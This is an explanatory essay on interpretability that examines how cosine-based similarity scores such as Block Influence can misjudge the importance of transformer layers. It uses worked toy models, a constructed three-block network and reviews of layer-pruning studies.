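# Similarity scores as explanations of neural network internals, and when they mislead

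## What is a similarity score, and what does it stand in for?

A similarity score measures how alike two sets of a neural network's internal values are. Researchers often start with one when they want to know what part of a network does. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing layer 16 of OLMo, an open language model, reduced the model's accuracy by 66% on average over ten datasets. Yet a similarity score suggests that this layer does almost nothing, because the values that leave it point almost the same way as the values that enter it.

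Similarity scores are common in interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. Knowing what a score compares helps explain how it can mislead.

### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. A layer's activation is the list it produces for a given input. Researchers treat a list of D numbers as a vector, an arrow in D-dimensional space. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, stacks the activations for N inputs into a table with N rows and D columns. Each row holds the layer's activation for one input, and each column holds one neuron's responses to all the inputs. Most similarity scores compare rows, columns or whole tables.

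Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. The stream starts out as a code for the token itself. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Part of that computation happens in attention heads, which work side by side and bring in information from other tokens, and part in a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which handles each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole thing as a sum, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

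stream after layer *k* = code for the token + everything the heads and MLPs in layers 1 to *k* have added

At the end, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with one fixed direction for each token in its vocabulary. These dot products are called logits, and the higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose a stream has only two numbers, and a layer receives (3, 4) and adds (1, −1), so the output is (4, 3). The dot product of the input and output is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. If the layer had added (−7, −1), the output would be (−4, 3), at right angles to the input, and the cosine would be 0. If it had added (3, 4), the output would be (6, 8), twice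 as long as the input, but the cosine would be exactly 1 because it doesn't depend on length.

A layer's Block Influence is 1 minus the cosine between its input and output, averaged over every token in a collection of texts. In the example with (4, 3), it would be 0.04. A low value means that the layer changes the direction of its input only slightly. Layer 16 of OLMo looks idle in this sense.

### Removing a part and replacing its activation

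The other way to learn what a part does is to interfere with it. In an ablation, the researcher runs the model as usual and records a measure of its performance, such as its accuracy or the logit of the correct word. The researcher then runs the model again, leaving the part out or replacing its activation with something uninformative, such as zeros or an average over many inputs. The part's effect is the difference in the measure between the two runs. When a whole transformer layer is left out, the residual stream passes to the next layer unchanged, so the model still gives an answer, though perhaps a bad one.

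Activation patching uses an activation from another input as the replacement, which makes for a narrower test. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and the question is whether one particular attention head has anything to do with it. The researcher runs the model on the same sentence with the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower and stores what the head produced. Then comes a second run on the original sentence, with the stored activation inserted at that head while everything else proceeds normally. If the logit of "Paris" drops from 12 to 7, the head's effect on this sentence is 5. Barez and colleagues cover both procedures with one formula, in which *M* is the chosen measure, *S* the part and *x* the input:

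effect of *S* on *x* = *M*(ordinary run on *x*) − *M*(run on *x* with the activation of *S* replaced)

This kind of number is a causal measure because it shows how the output changes when someone alters the part. It has its own weaknesses. For example, different replacements can give different results.

### Change, information and effect

Asking what a part of a network does can mean at least three things: how much the part changes its input, what information its activation carries, or how much the output depends on it. Even a toy model with a two-number stream can show that the answer to one doesn't necessarily determine the others, though people often expect a single score to answer all three.

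Suppose a model is meant to output "yes" if a sentence is a question. The first number in the stream records the language, 10 for English and −10 for French. The second number starts at 0. Layer A adds 1 to the second number if the sentence is a question, and layer B shrinks the first number to a tenth. The model outputs "yes" if the second number ends up above 0.5, and it doesn't use the first. An English question goes from (10, 0) to (10, 1) after layer A and to (1, 1) after layer B, so the model outputs "yes".

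On this sentence, one minus the cosine is 0.005 for layer A and 0.226 for layer B, so by this score B changes the stream about 45 times as much. But removing A leaves the stream at (1, 0) and flips the answer to "no", while removing B leaves it at (10, 1) and doesn't change the answer. You can read the sentence's language from the stream's first number without error at every point in the model, but replacing that number with its French value wouldn't change the answer.

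The same problem arises in real networks with probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a layer's activations. Barez and colleagues accept an accurate probe as evidence that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, since an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Position* in terms of the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. Even with more data, a probe estimates only whether a property can be decoded, not how the output would change if someone altered that property.

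Joshi and colleagues also give the analogy of two iron filings, one magnetised and the other not. No amount of careful looking, weighing or handling will show which is which, but a magnet will show it at once.

### The scores in use and the claims that rest on them

Claims that a layer is redundant often rest on its Block Influence score. Men, Xu and colleagues proposed the score in *ShortGPT* (2024) as a way to make language models smaller. They ran the model on ordinary text, scored every layer, and deleted the layers with the lowest scores. They reasoned that a layer that hardly transforms the stream contributes little. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the formula as a method for identifying redundant layers.

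To argue that two networks compute alike, researchers compare their activations on the same inputs. Comparing them neuron by neuron would be pointless, because neuron 5 in one network has no reason to match neuron 5 in another. CKA (centered kernel alignment), a score from 0 to 1, is instead based on pairs of inputs. It is high when inputs that have similar activations in one network also tend to have similar activations in the other. Klabunde and colleagues call this representational similarity and distinguish it from functional similarity, which is agreement between outputs. They note that two networks can have either kind of similarity without the other.

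A third family of scores compares features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions, in the hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can understand. Each learned unit, or latent, has an activation for each input and a fixed decoder direction, which it contributes to the sum when active. A high cosine between the decoder directions of two latents can suggest that they are the same feature. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) point out that one could also ask whether the two latents are active on the same inputs, or whether removing them changes the output in the same way, and that these criteria can disagree.

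The usual claim about a single neuron is that it detects a concept. The score compares the neuron's activations on a set of inputs with labels for whether the concept is present. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that is active on the first three. One common score divides the number of pictures where the neuron is active and the concept is present by the number where either is true. "Pet" scores 3/3 = 1, "dog" scores 2/3, and "animal" scores 3/6 = 0.5, so "pet" is the best match. The score describes which inputs go with high activation, but it doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the neuron.

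Researchers use direct attribution to support claims that an attention head produces an answer. Each head adds to the stream, and an answer's logit is the dot product of the stream with the answer's direction, so a head's share of the logit is the dot product of what it added with that direction (ignoring layer normalisation). If the head adds (3, 1) and the answer's direction is (0, 1), its share is 1. This score reflects both alignment and size, because a dot product, unlike a cosine, grows with length. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses such a score to find heads that look up something in the text and transform it, for instance by attending to "Paris" and contributing to "France". *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) uses one to credit individual heads with ruling out digits in a number-placement puzzle. It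 also reports what happens when the heads' activations are set to their average, which gives a causal measure to compare with the attribution.

### Why people use them

Researchers use similarity scores mostly because they take less compute than removing layers and measuring the loss of accuracy. A single run of the model passes through every layer, so T runs on T texts are enough to compute the cosine for all N layers. Hinostroza and colleagues count N × T runs for removing the layers one at a time. With 32 layers and 1,000 texts, that is 32,000 runs instead of 1,000, or hours instead of minutes. Measuring a loss of accuracy also requires texts with known right answers, whereas Block Influence and CKA work on any text.

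Comparing decoder directions takes even less computation. As *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) explains, the cosine comes directly from the SAE's weights, so there is no need to collect activations or run interventions. Direct attribution covers all the heads in one run, but someone has to specify the answer. Unlike these methods, concept matching needs labels, either from people or from another model.

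The toy model shows that removing a layer can matter a lot even when its output is *nearly* equal to its input. The assumption that such a layer is nearly dispensable also has intuitive appeal, because removing a layer whose output exactly equals its input changes nothing.

### Proxies and validity

A proxy is a quantity people measure in place of the one they want to know, usually because it is easier to measure. Block Influence directly measures how much a layer changes the direction of its input, but it is a proxy for what the model would lose without that layer.

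Validity is the degree to which a measure supports the conclusion someone draws from it, so a score cannot be valid or invalid by itself. A cosine of 0.96 is excellent evidence that a layer turned a vector by about 16 degrees, much weaker evidence that the model could do without the layer, and no evidence of what information the layer carries.

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the kind of evidence behind each one. In roughly half, a reader could take the claim to be stronger than the evidence allowed. This count is only a rough guide, because it depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and Joshi and colleagues blame unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable findings. Still, it suggests that researchers often measure one thing and draw conclusions about another, and nothing alerts them when they do. Reblitz-Richardson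 (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, documents six failures from one research programme and warns that both cosines and ablations can fail by returning a plausible number instead of an error.

A proxy can correlate with its target across many components and still be wrong about a particular one. Men and colleagues found a positive correlation between Block Influence and the damage from removing a layer. Hinostroza and colleagues, who tested other models, also found a relationship, though it was often weak or moderate. Even a respectable correlation can hide an important exception. For example, a hypothetical model has ten layers with scores of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10. Removing each one lowers accuracy by 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 points, in the same order, except that removing the layer with the second-lowest score lowers it by 20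 points instead of 4. The correlation between score and accuracy loss is still 0.65, but someone who deletes the two lowest-scoring layers will delete one of the two most important layers in the model.

This matters less when someone is using the score to shrink a model, because they will presumably test the result and notice a 20-point loss. But someone who concludes from a single layer's score that the layer does little may never run a test that would reveal the mistake.

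## Why can a small change inside a network have a large effect?

The argument that a low-scoring layer is dispensable assumes that small changes should have small effects. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted up to half the layers of some open models on this reasoning. They argue that if a layer's addition to the stream is small "in some appropriate sense", deleting the layer should change the next layer's output only slightly. They also warn that the effect of any deletion cascades, because every later layer then receives a different input. The argument therefore depends heavily on how "small" is defined, and Block Influence measures only the angle between a layer's input and output.

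### What the score and the effect depend on

Suppose a layer receives x and adds D, so that its output is x + D. Let r be the length of D divided by the length of x, and let t be the angle between them. The part of D that lies along x only stretches or shrinks the stream. The part at right angles to x turns it, by an angle of about r sin t (in radians) when r is small. The cosine of a small angle is about 1 minus half the angle's square, so

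Block Influence ≈ ½ r² sin² t

If D is a hundredth as long as x and at right angles to it, then r = 0.01, sin t = 1, and the score is 0.00005.

The effect on the model's output follows a different formula. A language model's loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, and training tries to reduce it. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the layer's output, a vector that records how fast the loss would rise if each number in the stream rose, allowing for everything the later layers do. For a small D,

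change in loss due to the layer ≈ D · g = r × (length of x) × (length of g) × cos a

where a is the angle between D and g. The change is negative if the layer helps, and removing the layer undoes it.

Suppose x has length 100, D has length 1 and g has length 2. If D points directly against g, the layer lowers the loss by about 2, and removing it would cut the probability of the correct token by a factor of about 7. If D is at right angles to g, removing the layer makes almost no difference to the loss. The score can be 0.00005 in both cases, and also when D points along g and the layer raises the loss.

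The score is quadratic in r, but the effect is linear. If D shrinks to a tenth of its length, the effect also shrinks to a tenth, but the score shrinks to a hundredth, so very small additions look less important than they are. Gromov and colleagues use the angle, divided by π, instead of its cosine, and the angle is linear in r. Both measures still rank the layers in the same order for any one token. A more serious problem is that neither measure includes g.

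The linear formula seems very accurate for small changes. *Chaos in reason* (2026) shifted a token's vector by various small distances and followed the shift through a language model. The shift's size at later layers grew as the 0.993 power of its initial size, where a power of 1 would mean exact proportion. Removing a whole layer can be a much bigger change. *AtP* (2024) describes a widely used shortcut called attribution patching, which applies the same formula to activation patching. D becomes the difference between a component's activations on two inputs, and a single backward pass through the model gives the estimate for every component. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) explains that the error comes from the curvature that a straight-line estimate leaves out. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of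 the error in GPT-2, an older language model.

Layer normalisation, the rescaling step before each layer's computation, is an obvious possible cause. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) explains that it makes the gradient vanish along the stream's own direction. This also suggests that Block Influence is right to leave out the part of D along x. But the same paper found that attribution patching was no more accurate on a version of GPT-2 retrained to run without layer normalisation than on the original.

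Using gradients doesn't necessarily rank layers better either. Hinostroza and colleagues used several scores to choose which quarter of Llama-3-8B to remove. Average accuracy fell from 70.0% to 59.5% with the cosine and to 52.4% with a gradient-based score. That score multiplies gradients by weights instead of by D, so this doesn't directly test the formula above. Still, I would use the formula to explain how the cosine can fail, not to replace it.

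### A network that fails without its lowest-scoring layer

Hinostroza and colleagues also prove that removing a layer with an arbitrarily small score can take a transformer from labelling every input correctly to labelling every input wrongly. Such a transformer exists for any set of distinct labelled inputs and any positive number, and the removed layer is its lowest-scoring one, with exactly that number as its score.

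A simplified model with three blocks (layers) and a stream of three numbers illustrates the idea. Every input starts as (0, 1, 0) and belongs to class 0. At the end, the model chooses class 0 if the first number is larger than the second, and class 1 if the second is larger. It doesn't use the third. Block 1 adds 100 to the third number. Block 2 adds 1 to the first number. Block 3 adds 100 times the first number to that number and subtracts 100 from the third.

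| Block | Stream after the block | Block Influence | Final stream if only this block is missing | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 100) | 0.9900 | (101, 1, −100) | Class 0, correct |
| 2 | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 | (0, 1, 0) | Class 1, wrong |
| 3 | (101, 1, 0) | 0.9899 | (1, 1, 100) | Tie |

Each block's score is calculated from the cosine between its input and output vectors. For block 1, the cosine between (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 100) is 1/√10,001 = 0.0100. For block 2, it is 10,001/(√10,001 × √10,002) = 0.99995. For block 3, it is 102/(√10,002 × √10,202) = 0.0101. Block 2 adds a vector a hundredth as long as its input and at right angles to it, as in the example above, and gets the same score, yet the whole answer depends on it. Block 1 has the lowest cosine and therefore the highest score, but the model can work without it.

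The printed proof contains two small errors, which are easy to correct and don't affect its conclusion. A block's MLP multiplies its input by one weight matrix, sets negative numbers to zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds a constant. The proof makes the second matrix the identity in blocks 1 and 2, but then block 1 would also add its input to itself and produce (0, 2, 100). The second matrix has to be zero, so that the MLP outputs only the constant. The printed formula for the third score also doesn't match the vectors, although with these numbers it happens to give the same value to four decimal places.

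The full theorem handles any number of classes by giving each class its own position in the stream. Block 2 marks the correct class. Block 3 amplifies that mark and slightly raises the score of a wrong class, which the network predicts if the mark is missing. The network treats each text as a single token and memorises its label. This construction shows that no similarity score is low enough to guarantee that a layer is dispensable. But nobody would train a network like this, so how often a low-scoring layer is indispensable in trained models has to be measured.

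In the construction, a later block amplifies a small change, and other blocks make large changes that don't matter. Both could occur in trained models. Amplification makes a low score misleading, while large irrelevant changes make high scores misleading and also push an important layer towards the bottom of the ranking.

### Amplification by later layers

In the construction, block 3 turns a difference of 1 into a difference of 101. Hinostroza and colleagues think similar growth explains the effect of removing layer 16 of OLMo. Their evidence is the layer's low score together with the damage from removing it, but they don't trace how the change grows from layer to layer.

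Other work has followed small changes through real models. In *Chaos in reason*, a change grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. If this pattern is typical, a layer's position matters a great deal, because changes made earlier grow more. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found that training makes each layer of the small Pythia models stretch changes more. But it also makes the directions that successive layers stretch most less aligned, so the total growth isn't simply the product of the layers' growth factors. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) reports very large growth in later layers for changes as small as 10⁻¹⁰, in almost any direction. At that scale the computer's rounding plays a part, so I wouldn't infer much from this result about the far larger changes that layers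 make.

*Output-Aware Block Influence* (Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whole layers. It reports the effect of removing the blocks of Gemma-3-12B one at a time. Removing a single block from a group in the middle, roughly blocks 20 to 28, multiplied the model's perplexity by up to 20. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss rose by up to about 3. Block Influence selects blocks from this group for deletion because their outputs point in almost the same direction as their inputs.

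Lemoi and colleagues then tried to account for downstream effects with the Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026. For each layer, the lens provides a matrix that estimates how a small change there would alter the final stream, averaged over many texts. They multiplied each block's input and output by this matrix before taking the cosine. One can also carry the vectors all the way to the logits. In the three-block network, which has one logit per class, doing so gives scores of 0 for block 1, 0.99 for block 2 and 0.29 for block 3, so the indispensable block moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

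Real models improved too, though less dramatically. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, after Lemoi and colleagues removed the eight lowest-scoring blocks.

| Model | Nothing removed | Block Influence | Cosine at the final stream | Cosine at the logits | Size of the change at the final stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.1 | 38.2 | 44.7 | 37.4 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.7 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 31.2 | 25.0 |
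| Gemma-3-12B | 60.0 | 31.3 | 50.6 | 50.7 | 28.8 |

On Gemma, measuring the cosine at the final stream recovers 19 points, which supports the idea that the ordinary score misses amplification. The results in the last column fit this idea less well. The score used there ranks blocks by the estimated size of their effect on the final stream. It does worse than Block Influence on all three models, even though it seems closer to what we want to measure. It mostly selects early blocks for deletion, and removing even one of these can be disastrous. The average matrix may be a poor guide to changes as large as losing an early block. Allowing for amplification helps only in some forms, and even the best version leaves these models well short of their original accuracy.

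### Large changes that make no difference

The third number in the construction is an unread direction, so changing the stream along it doesn't affect the output. Blocks 1 and 3 get their high scores mainly from adding and removing 100 there. While the 100 is present, it also makes the stream so long that block 2's addition is tiny in comparison. Without the 100, block 2 would turn (0, 1, 0) into (1, 1, 0), a 45-degree change in direction, and would score 0.29.

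Hinostroza and colleagues point out that many smaller numbers could take the place of the one enormous number. For example, 2,500 unread numbers of size 2 also have a combined length of 100. More generally, the amount of activity along a direction need not reflect its influence. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that a direction the lens picks out for its strong and consistent effect on the output can account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variation in the activations. Their proof is a two-dimensional example, so it too shows only what is possible.

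Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, had already found that a few coordinates can dominate cosines in real models. They compared the vectors of randomly chosen tokens in four language models of the time. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 contributed at least 99% of the average cosine. When they dropped one coordinate from XLNet's final layer, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. They also set coordinates to zero one at a time and found that those that dominated the cosine did not dominate the model's predictions. To correct the cosines, they first standardised each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They compared tokens with each other rather than a layer's input with its output, but the arithmetic is the same.

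Later models have even more extreme values, known as massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported values of about 2,600 and 1,500 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median size was 0.2. They appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that one or two early blocks add the huge values and a few late blocks add their opposites. Blocks 1 and 3 do much the same in the construction.

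Suppose that a token's vector, leaving out the two massive values, has length 20, and a layer adds a vector of length 20 at right angles to it. If the token doesn't have the massive values, this turns its vector by 45 degrees and the score is 0.29. If it does have them, its total length is about 3,000 and the score is 0.00002.

The comparison is limited in two ways. First, the model does use massive activations. Setting four of them to zero cut LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy from 69% to 37%, while setting them to their usual values did no harm. Later layers rely on them as constants, so they inflate the stream's length but carry little information about the particular input. Second, they occur at very few tokens. In LLaMA2-7B these are the first token and the first full stop or line break, and two tokens out of several thousand barely affect an average. Massive activations can therefore make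 the score nearly meaningless at those tokens, but I doubt they explain a low average for a whole layer. A coordinate that is large at every token, like the one in XLNet, is a bigger concern.

### Why later layers tend to score lower

The stream gets longer as layers add to it, which lowers the scores of later layers. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple model. If every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up, and the stream is about √L long after L layers. The next layer's addition has r = 1/√L. For an addition of the same size, the score falls from about 0.11 after 4 layers to about 0.008 after 64, roughly a fourteenth as much.

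But the model's answer comes from the final sum, in which both additions still have length 1, so their direct contributions to the output are equal. The score differs only because it compares each addition with the stream at that point. The early layer may still matter more, because later layers build on what it added.

Trained networks don't follow this simple model exactly. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's addition relative to the length of the stream drops sharply around the middle of the network and recovers only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed or on predictions for later tokens, but these layers were about as important as the earlier ones for the token the model was currently predicting. Most of these results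 come from ten maths problems, so the details may not generalise. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that a long stream makes it hard for late layers to change anything and wastes some of the model's capacity. Both papers could be right, since a late layer can do less than it might have done and still be more important than its score suggests.

### When the score and the effect must agree

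A low score does guarantee a small effect if there is a limit on how much the later layers can amplify a change. Let K be the largest factor by which they can multiply any change, and suppose that the stream has length H both before and after the layer. The distance between the layer's input and output is then H × √(2 × Block Influence), so

change in the final stream ≤ K × H × √(2 × Block Influence)

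*SPA-Cache* (2026) uses a similar argument, with an extra term for differences in length, to decide when a language model can reuse earlier computations. In the three-block network, K is 101 and H is about 100, so block 2's score of 0.00005 allows a change of up to about 101, which is what occurs. If K had been 1, the change could not have been larger than 1. The guarantee only sets an upper limit, so a high score doesn't imply a large effect, as block 1 shows.

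For ordinary models this guarantee has little practical use, because nobody can prove a small enough K. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) trained transformers with a built-in limit on how much the whole network could amplify a change to its input. A model with 145 million parameters and a limit below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time. To match the 39.4% of an ordinary model, the provable limit had to rise to 10²⁶⁴, which is too loose to rule out a large effect from a small change. Actual amplification is surely far lower, partly because successive layers stretch different directions, as Farid found.

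Someone who only wants to rank layers can get by with a weaker condition. Combining the two formulas from the start of the section gives

size of the effect ≈ √(2 × Block Influence) × (length of x) × (length of g) × |cos a| / sin t

The score ranks layers correctly if everything after the square root is the same for every layer. This means that the gradient should be about equally large in all layers, after allowing for the length of the stream, and the layers' additions should be about equally well aligned with the gradient. Some variation is harmless if the scores are far enough apart. If one layer scores 0.0004 and another 0.04, the square roots differ by a factor of 10, so the order is right unless the other terms combined are more than 10 times larger for the low-scoring layer. With scores of 0.010 and 0.012, a 10% difference in alignment is enough to reverse the order.

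Alignment can vary by far more than 10%. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine of around 1/64. A layer whose addition lies exactly along the gradient therefore has about 64 times the effect of a layer that adds an equally long vector in a random direction. Because the score is quadratic, the second layer would need a score about 4,000 times as high to match the first layer's effect.

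## Does a layer that barely changes its input matter?

Block Influence comes from research on pruning, which makes a model smaller by removing parts of it. Researchers have therefore often deleted low-scoring layers from trained models and measured the damage. These experiments are a better guide to how often such layers matter than the three-block network is.

### From a pruning rule to an explanation

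*On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) describes several rules for choosing which layers to drop, such as dropping alternate layers. One of the rules is a forerunner of Block Influence. It computes the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output at a special token that stands for the whole sentence, averages it over many sentences, and drops the layer if the average is above a threshold.

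Men and colleagues applied the idea to much larger models, using every token instead of one. They first removed single layers from Llama2-7B and Baichuan2-7B, and found that losing one from the middle or later part of the network often did little harm. Deleting batches of low-scoring layers also did surprisingly little harm. When LLaMA 2-13B lost 10 of its 40 layers, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell only from 55.0 to 52.2. So Block Influence often finds layers that a model can do without. But Men and colleagues concluded that a low-scoring layer is "therefore less important", which is a claim about what the layer does in the original model.

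Their own results suggest that layers can matter a great deal for one task even when removing them barely affects another. When they deleted layers making up about 27% of Llama2-7B, its score on MMLU, a test with four answer choices per question, fell from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score on XSum, which requires writing a one-sentence summary of a news article, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. Baichuan2-7B also lost nearly all its ability to summarise, though the two 13B models kept most of theirs.

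Gromov and colleagues took every possible group of neighbouring layers of a given size and measured the angle between the stream entering the group and the stream leaving it, at the last token of a text. They then removed the group with the smallest angle, which was usually deep in the network. Llama-2-70B could lose roughly half of its 80 layers before its MMLU score collapsed to the level of guessing.

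Gromov and colleagues also used the deletions to study what the deep layers do. Any amount of deletion harmed performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They took this as initial evidence that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling facts. The deep layers might instead be needed for writing long answers, but letting the model write out its reasoning on MMLU didn't make it more sensitive to deletion, so they favoured the first explanation. Their conclusion depends on the similarity score, because they used it to choose which layers to remove.

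He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, scored the attention part and the MLP of each layer separately. When they removed half the attention parts of Llama-2-70B, its performance fell by only 2.4%. They also mapped the scores across several datasets and found that some layers looked unimportant on all of them. They concluded that a layer's importance depends little on the task.

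Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) still interpret the score this way in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*. They divide the layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B into functional stages and call a layer "idle" if it belongs to the reasoning stage and the cosine between adjacent layers is above 0.95. They describe idle layers as adding little or no new information. But a cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, so a layer near the threshold can count as idle while adding a vector almost a third as long as the stream itself. Shao and colleagues do run a causal test, in which they store a stage's weights less precisely and look for damage, but they use it to find the stage that limits performance on a task and rely on the cosine to label layers idle.

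### Removing each layer in turn

Hinostroza and colleagues tested the score on Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, three open models with 32 layers each. They removed one layer at a time and measured the model's accuracy on ten datasets. Six are multiple-choice tests: BoolQ, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, PIQA and Winogrande. The model's answer is the option with the highest length-adjusted probability. The other four, C4, LIMA, CodeAlpaca and MathInstruct, are collections of text, and accuracy on them is how often the model correctly predicts the last token of a text.

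To compare tests with different numbers of options, they defined an accuracy-based score:

score = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

Chance is the accuracy of random guessing, and a negative difference counts as zero. Suppose a model gets 65% on a test with four options, where chance is 25%. If removing a layer lowers accuracy to 45%, the layer scores 1 − 20/40 = 0.5, because the model has lost half of its accuracy above chance. If accuracy falls to 25% or lower, the layer scores 1. If removing the layer raises accuracy to 75%, it scores −0.25. The formula only works if the full model does better than chance.

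The 66% average drop from removing layer 16 of OLMo is probably an average of this score. It can hardly be a drop in percentage points, because going from a perfect score to guessing on a test with two options is a drop of only 50 percentage points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, OLMo without layer 16 did no better than guessing.

Hinostroza and colleagues then compared the damage with the cosine-based score. They left out the first two and last two layers of each model because those are obviously important. That left 28 layers in each of three models, tested on ten datasets, for a total of 840 cases. The correlations were −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. A useful score should produce negative correlations here, because damage is measured as the change in accuracy, and removing layers that turn the stream more should lower accuracy more. But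 the relationship is weak. Based on the squared correlations, the score accounts for about 21% of the variation in damage in Pythia, 5% in Mistral and 2% in OLMo.

The correlation that Men and colleagues reported was positive only because they measured perplexity, which rises when a model gets worse. Including the first and last layers may also strengthen the correlation. The first layer of Pythia, for example, has a far higher score than the others, and removing the last layer of Llama2-7B raised its perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Layers like these can produce a strong correlation even if the score is nearly useless for the layers in between. Leaving them out makes the test harder and more relevant, since we already know that the first layer matters.

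In another respect the test is too hard, because the damage varies from one dataset to another while the cosine hardly changes. Suppose only half the variation in damage comes from differences between the layers' average effects. Then a score that gives each layer the same value on every dataset can't have a correlation larger than √0.5, or about 0.71, even if it predicts those averages perfectly. The reported correlations therefore show that the score poorly predicts a layer's effect on a particular task, but they probably understate how well it predicts average damage over many tasks.

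### How wrong are the rankings?

Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the 28 layers by each measure and found that the cosine gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. A random ranking would give the wrong rank in 27 cases out of 28, or 96.4%. Out of 840 cases, the cosine was exactly right about 52 times, while guessing would be right about 30 times. The cosine contains some information, but the rate of exact misses is a poor way to measure how much.

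Even an excellent score would miss many exact ranks, because the ranks by accuracy are themselves uncertain. Suppose removing a layer changes 60 answers out of 1,000, with 35 going from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 1 point, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. Another layer with a true effect of 1.5 points could easily rank below it. When many layers have effects of a point or two, their exact order is largely luck, and a broad division into important and unimportant layers is more trustworthy. Hinostroza and colleagues found that about 500 samples were enough to separate these two groups in Llama-3-8B, though the scores still differed somewhat from those with 3,000 samples.

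They tried to allow for small errors by counting only substantial ones, which made up 53.6% of cases. But they defined "substantial" by the colour of the cells in a plot and didn't say how many places off a rank must be. The interpretation of the 53.6% depends heavily on that threshold, because the chance that a random ranking of 28 layers puts a layer more than *k* places off is (28 − *k*)(27 − *k*)/28².

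| An error counts as substantial if the rank is wrong by | Rate for a random ranking |
|---|---|
| More than 3 places | 76.5% |
| More than 5 places | 64.5% |
| More than 7 places | 53.6% |

The cosine did much better than chance if the threshold was three places, but only as well as chance if it was seven. The correlations and the number of exact hits suggest that the score is somewhat better than chance, so the threshold was probably lower than seven. Either way, the 53.6% figure can't support a precise claim about how often the score fails.

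The evidence from individual layers is much stronger. OLMo loses two thirds of its above-chance accuracy without layer 16, which sampling noise can't plausibly explain. In Pythia, layers 17 to 31 looked nearly irrelevant by the cosine on all four text collections that Hinostroza and colleagues followed through training, yet removing some of these layers did considerable damage. It therefore isn't safe to assume that a particular layer is unimportant because its score is low. It is harder to estimate how often that assumption would be wrong, especially since the researchers picked out layer 16 as a striking case after seeing the results.

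### Does importance depend on the task?

Hinostroza and colleagues confirmed that the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output is nearly the same on every dataset. Each layer turns the stream by a similar angle whether the text is about maths, code or everyday life. They went beyond this finding when they inferred that each layer is also about equally important for all three.

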